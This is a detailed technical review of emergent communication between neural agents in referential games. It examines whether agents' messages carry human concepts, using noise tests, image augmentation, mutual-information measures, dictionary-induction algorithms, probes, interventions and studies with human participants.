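Bouchacourt and Baroni then replaced the photographs with random numbers and let the best agents from each game play without further training. Guessing would win half the time.

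| Trained on | Tested on same pictures | Tested on different pictures | Tested on noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| same pictures | 100% | 72% | 95% |
| different pictures | 98% | 83% | 87% |

They also gave the sender 1,000 pairs of noise inputs twice, making each member of the pair the target once. In more than 99 per cent of pairs, the sender's preferred symbol changed when the target did. This supports the earlier inference that the sender compares the target with the distractor instead of using each symbol for a fixed set of inputs.

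Bouchacourt and Baroni conclude that the agents rely on low-level relations between the inputs and have not extracted conceptual information. The first claim is plausible, but success on noise does not establish the second. Suppose the agents judge which of two photographs is more animal-like by computing a weighted sum of each one's 4,096 numbers, and the symbol indicates whether the target's score is higher. Noise inputs also have scores, although nothing about them is animal-like, and two noise inputs almost never have exactly the same score. The agents would therefore win nearly every game on noise, and the symbol would change whenever the target switched from one input to the other.

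The noise test shows that the agents can communicate without any objects in their input, as long as they compute the same function of it. It doesn't show whether that function tracks anything conceptual in photographs, but the table contains some evidence on this. Agents that had trained on identical pictures still won 72 per cent of games in which they saw different ones, so they must have used something that pictures of one concept tend to share, even if it was only the usual background.

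Kouwenhoven, van Dijk and colleagues (2024), in *The Curious Case of Representational Alignment*, found the same drift with a newer vision network, DINOv2, and a sender that received only the target. They then tried to prevent it by adding a penalty to the training objective:

(1 − RSA between sender and receiver) + (1 − RSA between sender and input) + (1 − RSA between receiver and input)

The penalty kept both agents' representations close to DINOv2's, but the agents still communicated about noise at a rate above chance. Agents can therefore succeed on noise even when their representations preserve the similarities between inputs.

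The penalty did not make the messages better at conveying what a scene shows, either. Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested the agents on Winoground, a set of picture pairs whose captions use the same words in a different order, such as a tree that smashed into a car and a car that smashed into a tree. Agents trained with the penalty did no better on these pairs than agents trained without it. Kouwenhoven and colleagues point out that the penalty governs how the agents represent pictures and has no direct effect on what they communicate about them.

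They also found that agreement between agents can distort topographic similarity, a popular measure of structure in messages. It is the correlation between how similar two inputs are and how similar their messages are, and researchers often treat a high value as a sign of language-like structure. Without the penalty, its correlation with the RSA score between sender and receiver was 0.84. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suspect that regular messages make it easier for the receiver to match the sender's representations. If so, a high value may reflect how well two agents have adapted to each other rather than how closely their messages follow human distinctions.

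### Training on altered copies

Dessì and colleagues trained the agents' vision from scratch on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs, without human labels. The sender saw only the target and chose one of 2,048 symbols. The receiver had to find the target among 127 distractors, so a random guess would be right 0.8 per cent of the time. The agents shared a vision network in some versions and trained separate ones in others.

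To counter low-level strategies, they used image augmentation, which randomly crops, recolours and blurs a picture to give each agent its own altered copy. A sender that relied on the brightness of a particular patch would then fail, because the receiver's copy might have a different brightness there or lack the patch.

| Training pictures | Vision network | Unaltered photographs | Altered photographs | Noise |
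|---|---|---|---|---|
| identical | separate | 91.2% | 1.9% | 43.4% |
| identical | shared | 92.8% | 0.9% | 84.7% |
| altered | separate | 81.5% | 65.6% | 0.8% |
| altered | shared | 82.2% | 64.4% | 0.8% |

Agents trained on altered copies lost about ten points on ordinary photographs and could no longer communicate about noise at all. Cropping and recolouring a picture of a dog usually leaves the dog recognisable, so a person who had described the original could still pick it out. But for agents trained on identical pictures, these changes reduced success from over 90 per cent almost to chance. Their symbols must have depended on details that cropping, recolouring or blurring destroys. The results on noise cannot establish this, because they don't show how agents treat photographs.

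Failing the noise test is also ambiguous, because training on blurred and recoloured copies teaches a vision network to ignore fine detail, and noise consists only of fine detail. The network may then represent two noise pictures almost identically, whether or not it recognises objects.

Dessì and colleagues also trained the informed sender in their own game, using a vision network pretrained on ImageNet's labels. Even without augmentation, it did no better than chance on noise, although the same design had done well on noise in 2018. They don't explain the difference, but one possible reason is that their noise consisted of pixels and passed through the vision network. In 2018, the noise apparently went to the agents as vectors, with no network to filter it. The new game also had 127 distractors instead of one, and the informed sender found the target in only 31 per cent of games on photographs.

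### What the symbols had in common

The noise test doesn't settle what the symbols stand for, so Dessì and colleagues compared them with ImageNet's 1,000 category labels. They used normalised mutual information, which measures on a scale from 0 to 1 how much knowing the symbol narrows down the label, and vice versa. Agents with separate vision networks scored 0.58 after training on altered copies and 0.50 after training on identical pictures.

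Both figures look high, but the chance level is high too. The test set held about 50,000 photographs, 50 for each label, and the agents used just over 2,000 symbols, which makes about 24 photographs per symbol. If a sender handed out its symbols at random, the 24 photographs would nearly all have different labels, but knowing the symbol would still narrow 1,000 labels down to about 24. The score would be

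(log 1,000 − log 24) / ½ (log 1,000 + log 2,044) ≈ 0.51

and slightly lower if the sender used some symbols more than others. A score of 0.50 is therefore hardly better than chance, and 0.58 is a modest improvement on it.

Dessì and colleagues checked their scores against shuffled data. The agents with a shared vision network and no augmentation, which had done best on noise, showed no significant link between symbols and labels. The agents with separate networks and no augmentation did show one, even though they found the target in 43 per cent of noise games. So agents that can communicate about noise may still use symbols related to human categories, though here the relation was weak. Dessì and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the agents' vision networks. It classified fewer than 5 per cent of photographs correctly using the networks of agents without augmentation, and about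 60 per cent using those of agents with augmentation.

A second measure shows a clearer difference. It averages how close two photographs with the same symbol are in WordNet, a hierarchy of English word meanings in which cats are closer to dogs than to skyscrapers. With separate networks, augmentation raised this average from 0.08 to 0.18 on a scale up to 1. Grouping photographs by the output of SimCLR, a vision network trained on altered copies without communication, also gave 0.18. The altered copies probably explain much of the increase, since exchanging symbols did no better than this grouping.

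Dessì and colleagues also displayed randomly chosen photographs for the nine most frequent symbols of one sender trained with augmentation. The groups included birds on branches, dogs indoors and objects that glow in the dark. English can express all of these, though not in one word. The sender also used the first three symbols for similar pictures when the photographs came from categories outside the training set.

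But the properties that trigger the symbols may be simpler than these descriptions. The sender might use the "birds on branches" symbol for any small shape among thin lines, and nobody tested it on bare branches or on birds held in a person's hand. For another of the nine symbols, a quarter of the photographs showed people, mostly against dark backgrounds. Dessì and colleagues left these photographs out of the display and say that the backgrounds fit the symbol's theme. The background may well matter more than the object for that symbol.

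### Codes that identify a picture without describing it

A sender can win a referential game by computing a hash, something like a fingerprint, from the target's pixels. Mihai and Hare (2021), in *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games*, measured how close agents come to this strategy. They used Havrylov and Titov's game with small pictures from ten classes, 127 distractors and messages of up to five symbols. The receiver ranks all 128 candidates by how well they fit the message. Pictures of the target's class would have an average rank of about 7 if the message conveyed only the class, and about 60 if it were an ideal hash.

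| Vision network | Success, same picture | Average rank of target's class | Success, altered copies | Average rank of target's class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| trained on labels, then fixed | 90% | 46 | 48% | 38 |
| random weights, fixed | 93% | 52 | 42% | 48 |
| learned during the game | 94% | 57 | 72% | 42 |

On identical pictures, the agents that learned their own vision won most often, and their messages came closest to a hash. Using altered copies moved their messages about a third of the way towards conveying only the class. Adding a second task, in which the sender had to work out how far its picture had been rotated, lowered the rank further, to 37, but success fell to 53 per cent. Making messages more meaningful by this measure reduced performance in nearly every comparison.

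However, the measure counts only classes, and a good description can contain much else. If a person described a picture as "a yellow car from the front", other yellow things might fit the description better than a blue car from behind, which would worsen the score. Mihai and Hare accept that they can't tell how much of the remaining information is describable and how much is a hash robust enough to survive the alterations. They suggest that separating the two would require pictures with detailed labels for attributes as well as objects.

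A low-level property such as colour, which is close to the raw pixels, can also be easy to translate because English has ordinary words for it. In *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input* (2018), agents learned to see from the pixels of artificial scenes. In the basic game, they used 1,068 messages for 3,000 objects. When the agents had different viewpoints, so that an object's position in the picture was no longer a reliable cue, they used only eight messages, which mainly conveyed colour.

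Pairing agents with different vision networks is another check, because two agents cannot communicate through a feature that only one of them detects. Mahaut, Franzon and colleagues (2023), in *Referential communication in heterogeneous communities of pre-trained visual deep networks*, paired seven existing networks that differed in design or training. With 64 candidates and messages of 16 numbers, pairs with different networks found the target 95.3 per cent of the time, compared with 99.3 per cent for pairs with the same network. Mahaut and colleagues conclude that the messages are not only about low-level features. This is reasonable, but different networks can detect the same edges and textures, and six of the seven had learned from human labels.

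### How vision and messages shape each other

Researchers can change what an agent's vision emphasises and see whether its messages change too. *Mutual Influence between Language and Perception in Multi-Agent Communication Games* (Ohmer, Marino and colleagues, 2021) did this with 64 artificial objects that combined four colours, four sizes and four shapes. All three attributes mattered equally for finding the target. Each message was three symbols long, with four symbols to choose from, so there were exactly 64 possible messages, enough for one per object.

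Ohmer and colleagues trained vision networks to name the 64 objects, which all of them did with over 97 per cent accuracy. They then used RSA to compare the similarities between objects in each network's representations with a template in which two objects are alike if they share a given attribute. The ordinary network scored 0.63 for colour, 0.10 for size and 0.06 for shape. Ohmer and colleagues suggest that it favours colour because pictures reach a network as separate red, green and blue values. To create other preferences, they changed the training labels. A network with a shape preference, for example, learned to give part of its answer for a small red cube to all other cubes. This raised its score for shape to 0.75 and reduced the others almost to zero.

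The agents' messages followed these preferences. On a scale where 1 means the messages fully determine an attribute, the average score was 0.87 for attributes that the vision networks emphasised and 0.47 for the rest. So if such a sender has a symbol for "red" and none for "cube", the reason may be its vision network rather than the game, which rewarded both distinctions equally. The sender's preference had more influence than the receiver's. Ochiai and colleagues observed a similar imbalance in their game without targets, where agents with very different vision networks settled on sequences that followed one agent's visual similarities more closely than the other's.

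Ohmer and colleagues also tested the reverse influence, of communication on vision, by letting the vision networks change during the game. A receiver that started with the usual preference for colour and learned from a sender that emphasised shape came to represent shape more strongly and colour less. The similarities it represented between images also moved closer to the sender's. This resembles the convergence that Bouchacourt and Baroni found, but here the agents' representations came to reflect the three attributes better overall. Their RSA score rose from 0.44 to an average of between 0.52 and 0.57.

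A second task probably explains the difference. Ohmer and colleagues kept training the networks to name the objects while the agents played, so representations that lost information about colour, size or shape would have made naming less accurate. In control runs without the naming task, the networks still shifted towards whichever attribute the messages emphasised, but the overall improvement disappeared.

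## Testing messages for human concepts

When people have labelled the things that agents communicate about, researchers can test directly whether the messages carry the labelled concepts. The tests differ in what they count as carrying a concept, so the same messages can score well on one test and badly on another.

### Counting symbols against concepts

Suppose a sender transmits one of three symbols in each of 100 games. In every game a single property (red, round or large) sets the target apart from the distractors. The table counts how often each symbol went with each property:

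| | Red | Round | Large | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol 1 | 30 | 6 | 4 | 40 |
| Symbol 2 | 20 | 8 | 2 | 30 |
| Symbol 3 | 2 | 10 | 18 | 30 |
| Total | 52 | 24 | 24 | 100 |

If each symbol stands for its most common concept, as in the purity calculation, symbols 1 and 2 both mean "red" and symbol 3 means "large". This explains 30 + 20 + 18 = 68 messages, although translating every symbol as "red" would explain 52.

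One-to-one matching assigns each concept to only one symbol. The best of the six possible dictionaries translates symbol 1 as "red", 2 as "round" and 3 as "large", which explains 30 + 8 + 18 = 56 messages. Symbols 1 and 2 both mostly mean red, so the dictionary would explain 12 more messages if it could translate both as "red". Such synonyms hardly matter to someone who only wants to read the messages, but they are evidence against the claim that the sender has one word per concept.

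Mutual information needs no dictionary. It measures how much the message M reduces uncertainty about the concept C:

I(M, C) = Σ p(m, c) × log [ p(m, c) / ( p(m) p(c) ) ]

For the table this is 0.34 bits, out of 1.48 bits of uncertainty about the concept. Random symbols would also share a little information with the concepts, because counts from 100 games never come out perfectly even. Adjusted mutual information (AMI) corrects for this:

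AMI = ( I − E[I] ) / ( max( H(M), H(C) ) − E[I] )

Here H(M) and H(C) are the entropies of the messages and concepts, and E[I] is the average mutual information after shuffling the messages among the games. In the example, E[I] is about 0.03 bits and the larger entropy is 1.57 bits, so the AMI is about 0.20. If the sender merged symbols 1 and 2, the matching score would rise from 56 to 68. The mutual information would fall only from 0.34 to 0.33 bits, because the choice between the two symbols conveys almost nothing about the concept.

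*Emergence of Communication in an Interactive World with Consistent Speakers* (2018) introduced an earlier score, context independence. For each concept, it takes the symbol that most strongly indicates it and multiplies the probability of the concept given the symbol by the probability of the symbol given the concept. The average for the table is 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1. This score allows symbol 3 to mean both "round" and "large", but it penalises the use of two symbols for "red".

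### What trained agents score

In *Emergent Communication of Generalizations*, Mu and Goodman (2021) used AMI to compare three games with pictures of coloured shapes. In the reference game, the sender identifies a single picture. In the set game, it conveys which ten of twenty pictures fit a concept such as "red triangle" or "blue or rectangle". The concept game is the same except that the sender and receiver see different pictures. Messages have up to five symbols from a set of 14. Random guessing succeeds 50 per cent of the time.

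| Game | Success with new concepts | Entropy of messages for one concept | AMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 98% | 7.3 bits | 0.04 |
| Set | 87% | 3.9 bits | 0.59 |
| Concept | 75% | 2.4 bits | 0.66 |

An entropy of 7.3 bits corresponds to about 160 equally common messages for the same concept, and 2.4 bits to about five.

The AMI of 0.04 is not conclusive on its own, because the measure treats each message as a single unit. If a sender had one symbol for "red" and another for the position in the picture, its messages for two red triangles in different places would count as unrelated. But Mu and Goodman's other results make it unlikely that the messages had this kind of structure. In the reference game, similar concepts did not get similar messages. When agents trained on the reference game were moved to the concept game, their success fell to 50 per cent, even though the concepts were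 the familiar combinations of shape and colour. Agents moved from the concept game to the reference game still reached 83 per cent.

The high AMI in the concept game is partly a result of the game's design. The targets were pictures that fit a human concept, so the agents could win only by conveying that concept or something close to it. This shows that agents can learn human concepts when rewarded for it, but not that they would do so otherwise. Even with this reward, the AMI reached only 0.26 for photographs of birds, where the concept was the species.

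In *Concept-Best-Matching*, Carmeli, Belinkov and Meir (2024) apply one-to-one matching to similar games. When a message has several words, they count each word once for each concept that defines the targets, so a two-word message for "red triangle" adds to four cells of the table. The Hungarian algorithm then finds the matching with the highest total. They divide this total by the sum, over all games, of the number of words or concepts in each game, whichever is larger.

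One of their games has artificial objects with five attributes and ten values each, which makes 50 concepts. The agents' words were either ordinary symbols or short strings of binary digits:

| Concepts defining the targets | Type of word | Words used | Success | AMI | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| one | symbol | 18 | 86% | 0.72 | 0.38 |
| one | binary string | 50 | 92% | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| up to four | symbol | 36 | 63% | 0.03 | 0.24 |
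| up to four | binary string | 64 | 77% | 0.05 | 0.23 |

The 0.38 in the first row is about as high as it could be. If the 50 concepts are equally common, 18 words can match at most 18/50 of them, or 36 per cent. The highest possible AMI is log 18 / log 50, or 0.74, which is also close to the observed value. The 0.38 is therefore not evidence of an erratic code. The sender must have used its words very consistently, but for categories broader than the labels, with about three concepts to a word.

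In the last two rows, AMI falls almost to zero while the matching score stays above 0.2. Carmeli and colleagues suggest that AMI works poorly when there are many different messages and phrases. However, the matching score is not corrected for chance. Shuffling the symbols in the table of 100 messages would still leave at least 35 matches on average, so some of the 0.24 may also be due to chance.

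Synonyms also make the two measures disagree in practice. In a game with 17 concepts about shapes, senders with binary strings used 26 words and senders with ordinary symbols used 11. The larger vocabulary had a higher AMI (0.85 against 0.76) but a lower matching score (0.52 against 0.62), because with 17 concepts, at least nine of the 26 words had to remain unmatched.

### Finding the meaningful parts of a message

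One-to-one matching takes for granted that each symbol is a word. Boldt and Mortensen (2025), in *Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language*, let the data decide how long the meaningful parts are. Their algorithm is called CSAR, for "count, select, ablate, repeat":

1. List every string of adjacent symbols that occurs in the messages, and every combination of labelled properties.
2. For each pair, compute the mutual information between the presence of the string and the presence of the properties.
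3. Add the pair with the highest value to the dictionary.
4. Delete the string and the properties wherever they occur together.
5. Repeat with what is left.

The deletion prevents the algorithm from assigning a second string a meaning that the first already explains. The algorithm also needs a rule to exclude strings that signal the absence of a property, because these have high mutual information too. For example, in the table of 100 messages, symbol 3 and "red" have the highest mutual information of any pair but occur together only twice.

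Since nobody knows the correct dictionary for an emergent protocol, Boldt and Mortensen first tried the algorithm on artificial languages with known dictionaries, where it did better than standard methods for aligning words. They also ran it on English captions, using the objects labelled in each picture as the meanings. It matched "cat" with cat and "skier" with person and skis, but further down the list it matched "sink" with toothbrush and "bride" with dining table and tie. An English speaker can tell that the later matches are associations rather than translations, but the same mistake would be hard to notice in a dictionary of agents' messages.

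The agents' dictionaries were long. In a game where the targets had four attributes with four values each, 16 entries would be enough, but CSAR produced 223, with strings averaging about three symbols. For Mu and Goodman's reference game it produced 1,124 entries, and the entropy of the strings for a given meaning was 2.99 bits, equivalent to about eight equally common synonyms. The concept game had the equivalent of two synonyms. Boldt and Mortensen point out that training penalises ambiguous messages but not redundant ones. Some entries from the concept game are easy to read, such as 32 for "circle", 7 7 for "not blue" and 6 12 6 12 for "green or yellow".

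Most entries stand for a single property, which Boldt and Mortensen tentatively read as a sign that the agents build messages from simpler parts. But the algorithm can also produce a dictionary for random messages, so it would help to rerun it with shuffled meanings and see how many entries remain. Agents may also have the concepts even if their messages lack clear parts. The agents in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* (2020) could refer to new combinations of properties even though their messages did not divide into recognisable parts.

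The algorithm in *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* looks for rules without exceptions. It groups the messages by a labelled property, such as the shape in the picture, and searches each group for positions where the symbol never changes. It treats positions that vary together as a combination, then discards positions that are the same in all groups. ASRD would find no rules in the table of 100 messages, because every symbol occurs with every concept. The paper removes messages beforehand if they make up less than 15 per cent of those for a given type of picture. Applying that threshold to each concept in the table would still leave at least two symbols per concept.

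The researchers tested ASRD on ten senders that described pictures of two shapes in one of four spatial relations. With one way of processing the pictures, seven of the ten symbols in each message never changed. The other three carried some information about the shapes. For example, they were 10-10-10 when both shapes were filled but different. They carried no information about the spatial relation. This lack of information may partly explain why the receivers found the right picture in only 23.5 per cent of games.

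With photographs of people, animals and round objects, the success rate was about 95 per cent, and ASRD found 12 to 25 rules per sender. One rule linked a combination of symbols to skateboarding, but the sender may be responding to the usual background of skateboarding photographs, as with dolphins and water.

### Red circles and blue squares

Protocol C in the four-object example used symbol 1 for red circles and blue squares, and symbol 2 for red squares and blue circles. Suppose that all four objects are equally common, that there are many games, and that people have labelled only colour and shape. The methods would give these results for protocol C and for a code that sorts by colour:

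| Method | Protocol C | Code that sorts by colour |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting colour from the symbol | 50% correct | 100% correct |
| AMI with colour labels | 0 | 1 |
| AMI with a separate label for each object | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One-to-one matching | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| CSAR | two meanings for each symbol | one colour for each symbol |
| ASRD | no rules | one rule for each colour |

The colour code scores only 0.5 on matching because each object has two labelled properties and the message has one word. Protocol C scores 0.25, about the same as random symbols, but the matching algorithm would still return a dictionary for it, such as one that translates symbol 1 as "red" and symbol 2 as "square".

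AMI with a separate label for each object cannot distinguish the two codes, because both narrow four objects down to two and the score does not depend on whether those two are alike. Zion et al. cite a related finding that mutual information between messages and inputs is not enough to predict how well a protocol carries over to other tasks.

CSAR is the only method in the table that recovers protocol C, because it considers combinations of properties. It would list "red circle" and "blue square" as separate meanings of symbol 1, as a dictionary lists two meanings of "bank". The list would be the same whether the sender has two categories or a single one that English has no word for. If someone added a label for "red circle or blue square", the other methods would recover the protocol too.

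### Probes and control labels

For vector messages, which can't be counted in a table, researchers can train a probe, a simple model that predicts a labelled property from a message or an internal representation. But the probe may learn a grouping that the sender doesn't use. Suppose a sender had a separate symbol for each of 463 concepts. A probe could memorise which symbols go with animals and predict "animal" perfectly, even though the sender had never grouped animals together.

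Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, check for this with random labels. They trained probes to predict the part of speech of English words from the vectors that the language model ELMo produces for them. For the control task, they gave each word a random part of speech, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them word by word. They define selectivity as the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the control labels.

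A linear probe predicted the real labels with 97.2 per cent accuracy and the random ones with 71.2 per cent, a difference (called selectivity) of 26.0 points. A more flexible probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The flexible probe could learn nearly any labelling of the words, but accuracy on the real labels alone would make the two probes look equally informative.

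For the agents, each concept should get a random label, so "dog" and "lorry" might share one label and "cat" and "chair" another. If the sender has a symbol for every concept, a probe can learn the random labels as easily as "animal", and selectivity is zero. If the sender has one symbol for animals and one for everything else, the probe can still predict "animal" perfectly but does little better than chance on the random labels.

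However, low selectivity doesn't prove that a category is missing. If a message began with a symbol for "animal" and ended with one for the particular species, a flexible probe could learn both the real labels and the random ones. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) similarly questions whether success on a control task can be attributed to the probe alone. Its probe reached 74.48 per cent on random labels, which would make it the least selective of those compared, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

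Control labels can also rule out a specific alternative explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which of a language model's internal states will lead to a correct answer. States from early in the model's reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. In one control, the researchers shuffled the labels only among states at the same position. The probes still did better with the real labels, so their accuracy did not come from position alone. To test whether messages carry "dolphin" rather than "water", one could likewise shuffle the "dolphin" label only among photographs that show water.

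### Information the receiver uses

A selective probe shows that information is present, but the information may have no effect on the receiver's choice. Information can also be lost before it reaches the message. In one game in *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input*, a linear probe could read an object's position from the sender's visual representation with 89.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. But the sender used only five messages, which sorted the objects perfectly by colour. Someone who probed only the visual representation could have wrongly concluded that the agents communicated about position.

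The same can happen between the message and the receiver. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, two agents exchange messages and then each choose an action, and their rewards depend on both choices. In the smallest version of the game, the mutual information between the messages and their senders' actions was 0.202. The researchers then trained new agents but replaced every message with a random one before delivery. The original messages could no longer affect the receivers, but their mutual information with the senders' actions was still 0.198.

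The correlation arose because the same layers of each agent's network produced both the action and the message, so anything that affected one tended to affect the other. With separate networks, the mutual information fell to 0.028.

The researchers measured the message's effect on the receiver by changing the message, keeping the rest of the game fixed, and recording how the receiver's action probabilities changed. The change in probabilities was negligible in 89 per cent of the smallest games and 99.9 per cent of the largest.

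In a referential game, a receiver that wins more often than chance must be using the messages, but this does not show which of their contents it uses. AMI, one-to-one matching, CSAR and ASRD can't show this either, because they use only the sender's messages and the labels. Suppose CSAR has found a string that seems to mean "red" and another that seems to mean "blue". An intervention could test them like this:

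1. Take a message for a red circle and replace the "red" string with the "blue" one.
2. Give the altered message to the receiver, with a red circle, a blue circle, a red square and a blue square as candidates.
3. Record whether it now picks the blue circle.
4. Repeat with a replacement string that has nothing to do with colour.

If the receiver switches to the blue circle only in the first case, it treats the string as information about colour, or about something that correlates with colour in these pictures. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the altered message might be one that the sender never sends. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* warns of a similar problem with blanking messages, since doing so can disrupt a network even if the messages contained nothing useful.

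### Counterparts of "not", "and" and "or"

Andreas and Klein used an intervention to look for logical operations in vector messages. For negation, they collected pairs of messages f and f′ that made the receiver choose exactly the objects that fit a human description and its opposite, such as "green" and "not green". They then fitted a single matrix N to turn one into the other, by minimising

Σ ‖ N f − f′ ‖²

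Finally they applied N to other messages, gave the results to the receiver, and compared its choices with the negated description. For "and" and "or", they fitted a matrix that turns the sum of two messages into a third. The table gives the agreement, with a baseline in brackets that accepts only exact copies of the original targets:

| Operation | Individual objects | Whole scenes | All scenes tried |
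|---|---|---|---|
| not | 97% (50%) | 81% (12%) | 45% (3%) |
| or | 92% (58%) | 54% (9%) | 19% (1%) |
| and | 90% (81%) | 56% (19%) | 37% (1%) |

These figures measure what the receiver does, unlike a probe's accuracy, so they are evidence that the structure affects its behavior. The result for negation is the strongest, but it may be the easiest to get. The receiver makes a yes-or-no decision about each object, so negating a message only requires reversing all the decisions. Andreas and Klein observed that N roughly mirrors a vector across a central point. A receiver could respond to this mirroring by reversing its decisions whatever its categories were, including those of protocol C.

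The operations for "and" and "or" can't work by reversal alone, so they are more informative about how the agents combine concepts, even though the agreement is lower. All three tests used only messages that behaved exactly like some human description, so it is unknown whether the operations also work for other messages.

Mu and Goodman asked the same question about strings of symbols. They trained a small model to combine the sender's messages for two concepts, such as "red" and "triangle", into a message for "red and triangle", and another to do the same for "or". In the concept game, receivers given these constructed messages for combinations not in the training data chose correctly 70 per cent of the time. They scored 84 per cent with the sender's own messages, 56 per cent with its messages about the most similar other concept, and 50 per cent with random ones.

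The protocol must therefore combine concepts in some regular way, but not necessarily the way English does. One sender's message for "yellow and triangle" combined symbols from its messages for "yellow" and "triangle", but its message for "green and triangle" used symbols from "green" and none from "triangle". A reader who looked up the symbols one by one would miss the triangle.

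## Whether people can understand the messages

The tests described so far relied on labels, networks or simulated listeners. Researchers have also put people in the place of one of the agents, but the tasks they gave them differed considerably between studies.

In a guessing test, a person receives a message with a meaning already attached, usually an English word, and picks the target from several candidates. This measures whether the word leads people to the right choice. The usual baseline is random guessing, which is easy to beat because any word with some connection to the target will help. Giving people a word from a round with a similar target would show whether the particular word matters, and giving them another person's description of the target would show how well anyone could do.

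In a learning test, people see the symbols without explanation and work out the meanings from feedback. The test measures how easily people can learn the protocol. People can also memorize a handful of arbitrary symbols, so the proper baseline is an arbitrary code with the same number of symbols.

In a teamwork test, a person and an agent do a task together and are scored on the result. A team can score well because the agent plays well regardless of the messages, so the baseline should be the same team with random messages or none.

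### A sender that also learned names

Lazaridou and colleagues ran a guessing test with a sender that had learned some English. During training, the sender switched at random between the referential game and a naming task, in which it had to give ImageNet photographs their usual labels. There were 100 symbols, one for each label. Both tasks used the same internal layer, but the game did not reward the sender for using a symbol in line with its label.

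The agents still learned to win every game. The sender used 88 symbols. Purity rose from at most 46 per cent in the earlier games to 70 per cent, and its margin over chance rose from about 20 points to 37. The published margin is plausible, because it implies a chance level of 33 per cent, which fits the trend in the other games. In 632 test pairs, the target had one of the 100 labels. The sender used the matching symbol in 47 per cent of these pairs, compared with 1 per cent by chance. In the rest, it used a symbol with a different label, but the receiver still identified the target.

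For the test with people, Lazaridou and colleagues trained the agents again with the same naming task but new pictures for the game. These were regions of photographs from ReferItGame, a collection in which people had described such regions to one another. The agents again learned to communicate perfectly, this time with all 100 symbols. The researchers then followed these steps:

1. For each symbol, they drew three pairs of pictures for which the sender had used it and the receiver had chosen correctly. Two symbols had only two such pairs, so the total was 298.
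2. They replaced the symbol with its English label.
3. They showed people on the crowdsourcing platform CrowdFlower the two pictures and the word, and asked which picture was more related to it.
4. They collected ten answers for each pair.

People chose the target 68 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. This was still better than chance in a regression that allowed for differences between people and between words. People would average the same score if they knew the answer 36 per cent of the time and guessed otherwise.

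Few of the targets were things the sender had learned to name. The ReferItGame descriptions contained at least one of the 100 words for only 25 of the 298 pairs (8 per cent). Even if people were always right on these 25, they must have been right about 65 per cent of the time on the rest. Most of the success therefore came from looser associations. When the sender used "dolphin" for a stretch of sea, all ten people chose correctly, as did eight of ten when it used "fence" for a patch of land.

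### Shared categories or flexible readers

Lazaridou and colleagues compare these cases to metonymy, in which a word stands for something connected with its usual meaning, and find them encouraging. They are encouraging for communication, because people and agents don't need identical vocabularies if each adapts to the other, but they are much weaker evidence that people and agents share categories.

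A person who reads "dolphin" and sees no dolphin in either picture can work out that the sea is the better choice because they know where dolphins live. The sender may instead have a single category for dolphins and the water around them, so the person can choose correctly even though the two categories differ. The survey also encouraged this kind of inference, because its question was which picture was more related to the word, not whether the word fitted, and "neither" does not appear to have been an option.

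The survey can't show how much of the 68 per cent is due to people's flexibility, but two further tests could. One would mark the target and ask people to choose a word for it from the same 100. If they also often chose "dolphin" for the sea, the sender's usage would resemble theirs. A random choice would match the sender's word only 1 per cent of the time. The other test would use pairs that random draws rarely produce, in which the two possible categories conflict, such as a dolphin on a white background and a stretch of open sea. If the sender used its "dolphin" symbol when the sea was the target, nearly everyone would pick the wrong picture.

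*Emergent Discrete Communication in Semantic Spaces* leaves less room for association because it gives people no word for the target. In this 2021 study, participants saw a map of eight message vectors with class labels, then the position of an unlabelled vector, and had to decide which of two pictures it stood for. One picture always showed an animal and the other a vehicle, so participants only had to see whether the new vector lay among the animals or the vehicles. Success would show that the messages differ between animals and vehicles, but not whether they differ between finer categories.

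### Drawings

People may understand a message without a translation if it is a drawing. In *Learning to Draw*, Mihai and Hare (2021) trained a sender to draw a photograph with 20 straight black lines and a receiver to use the drawing to identify the photograph. The basic version trained them only to succeed at this game. Another version added a perceptual loss, which penalises differences between the pretrained network VGG's responses to the drawing and to the photograph.

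People then took the receiver's place. Six got no feedback, and six learned the right answer after each choice. Everyone played 30 rounds in each of five settings, with ten candidates per round, so random guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time.

| Candidates | Perceptual loss | Lines | Trained receiver | People without feedback | People with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| any photographs | no | 20 | 100% | 8% | 14% |
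| any photographs | yes | 20 | 93% | 38% | 38% |
| any photographs | yes | 50 | 100% | 37% | 43% |
| one per class | yes | 20 | 83% | 24% | 32% |
| one per class | yes | 50 | 90% | 39% | 42% |

Without the perceptual loss, the drawings worked perfectly for the trained receiver but were useless to people. With feedback, the number of correct answers rose from 15 to 25 out of 180, where guessing would give 18. Mihai and Hare report a p-value below 0.0001, but comparing 15 with 25 out of 180 gives about 0.09, so there is little evidence that people learned the code. They acknowledge that 30 rounds may be too few.

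They also conclude that people recognise the class of the target better than the particular photograph, even without the perceptual loss. The conclusion doesn't hold without that loss. Anyone who picks the right photograph also gets the class right, so the score for classes can't be lower than the score for photographs. With ten classes, guessing would give the right class about 19 per cent of the time, and people without feedback scored 15 per cent. With the perceptual loss and 20 lines they scored 56 per cent, so they clearly recognised what kind of thing the drawing showed.

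People could recognise the object in a drawing even if the sender had no category for it, because the perceptual loss makes the drawing resemble its photograph. A photocopier also makes recognisable pictures without sorting anything into categories. Drawings that left out what distinguishes one dog from another, but still looked like a dog to people, would be better evidence that the sender had a category. Agents had a reason to draw this way in the games with one candidate per class, where the class is enough to find the target. But people did no better with these drawings than they had at recognising classes in the other game, and with 20 lines they did considerably worse.

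Mihai and Hare also tried a vision network trained to rely on shape instead of texture, and described its drawings as much more interpretable. They judged this by eye, since the study with people did not compare the two networks.

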